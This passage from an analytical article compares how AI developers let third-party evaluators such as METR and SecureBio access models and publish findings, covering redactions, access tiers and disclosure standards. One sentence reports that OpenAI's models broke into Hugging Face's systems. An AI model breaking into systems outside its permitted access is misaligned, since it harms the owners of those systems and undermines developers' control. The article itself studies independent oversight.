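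Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and much deeper access. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News.

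SecureBio is in the first tier, so Anthropic could refuse to approve its whole review, even though SecureBio's principles let no developer remove an unfavourable result from a report. Approval is possible, since SecureBio has already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. Anthropic has also named the chapter that SecureBio is reviewing now, so if no review appears, outsiders can ask what happened. They could not do that for a company that silently left METR's four-company pilot.

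Reuters reported that Anthropic described its partnerships other than the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture's Faculty may therefore be less free than METR to publish a difficult judgement.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can have removed from METR's reports. METR may describe the nature of a removal and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. If a redaction made METR's hardest judgement impossible to follow, METR could tell readers.

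These rights don't help with information that METR never receives. Reuters lists customer data, privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR, and METR can't object to the redaction of something it hasn't seen. The architecture could matter because METR's four-company assessment asked whether any model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and the answer depends partly on how the model is built. METR would have to report such a gap in its scope statement, because a redaction summary statement would not cover it.

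The new terms did not cover METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research, and it is also unclear whether they would have kept much of the missing evidence in it. The missing estimates of algorithmic progress, for example, are not customer data or legal advice, and they would count as details of architecture only on a broad reading. But the news reports give only examples of the redaction categories, and the full list may be longer. A future dispute over similar estimates would be a good test of how narrow the categories are.

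Deep access can also make readers overestimate how much an assessment covers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a leading AI company and would spend much of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the inspectors that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those inspectors work in bigger teams with decades of experience. Readers may take "employee-level access" to mean that METR has examined the whole company, but employees also see only part of it.

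### OpenAI's terms and the White House agreement

OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing, according to Brundage and colleagues. Outsiders rarely see that much, because developers usually negotiate a separate confidential contract with each evaluator, and sometimes even the evaluator's name is secret. But readers can't tell from excerpts what the rest of the contract forbids. EU platform auditors, by contrast, have to attach their contract to the report.

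The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to change these practices with a letter, *Transparency about third-party AI evaluations*. Brundage and colleagues cite the letter and AEF-1 as a baseline for drafting such agreements. METR added its own proposal on 14 October 2026, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Timely publication matters because a developer that delays a report for six months may be running a different model by then, which can make a correct judgement useless.

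OpenAI's chief executive had promised independent evaluators employee-like access before METR made this proposal. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had worked at OpenAI for six days in the summer of 2026, investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Charnock and colleagues list severe limits on that work. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

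Yet Cotra later praised this report for its transparency. METR saw far more in its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, but the public can check much less of that report. More access for the assessor doesn't necessarily mean more information for readers, so a contract needs separate terms for what the assessor can see and what it can publish.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, UA.News reported. A company that commissions an independent evaluation could still choose any of the four disclosure options that Charnock and colleagues describe: publishing nothing, announcing only that a review took place, publishing a summary, or publishing a detailed report.

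### Could the assessor publish, and would readers know the scope?

Charnock and colleagues recommend the last of these. Evaluators working inside a company would publish a detailed report at least every three months, covering scope, findings and evidence, the main limitations and uncertainties, and any recommendations the company had not yet acted on. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. The table compares this proposal with the other standards and agreements.

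| Standard or agreement | Could an assessor publish its hardest judgement? | Would a reader know the scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | In the full report, but the public summary would probably omit it | In general terms |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Yes, unless the explanation is dangerous or reveals protected secrets | Yes, including gaps in access |
| EU Code of Practice | Depends on the evaluator's contract and on what the developer documents | Depends on the developer's report |
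| Anthropic's first tier | Only with Anthropic's approval | Only if Anthropic announces it or approves the review |
| Anthropic's second and third tiers | Yes, with redactions the evaluator can challenge | If the evaluator states it |
| Charnock and colleagues | Yes, probably among the uncertainties | Yes |

The first tier is the only arrangement in the table that clearly lets a company stop an assessor from publishing a hard judgement. Under most of the others, the assessor may publish one but does not have to. Even a duty to report uncertainties would not cover some of these judgements, because an assessor can argue over a question for weeks and end up confident of the answer.

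If a report from METR or SecureBio mentions no difficult judgements, readers can't tell whether the assessment was straightforward or the assessor left out an awkward passage to protect its relationship with the developer. Auditors of American companies have to state when they found no critical audit matters. A standard could require the same of AI assessors without giving them any more access than they have now.
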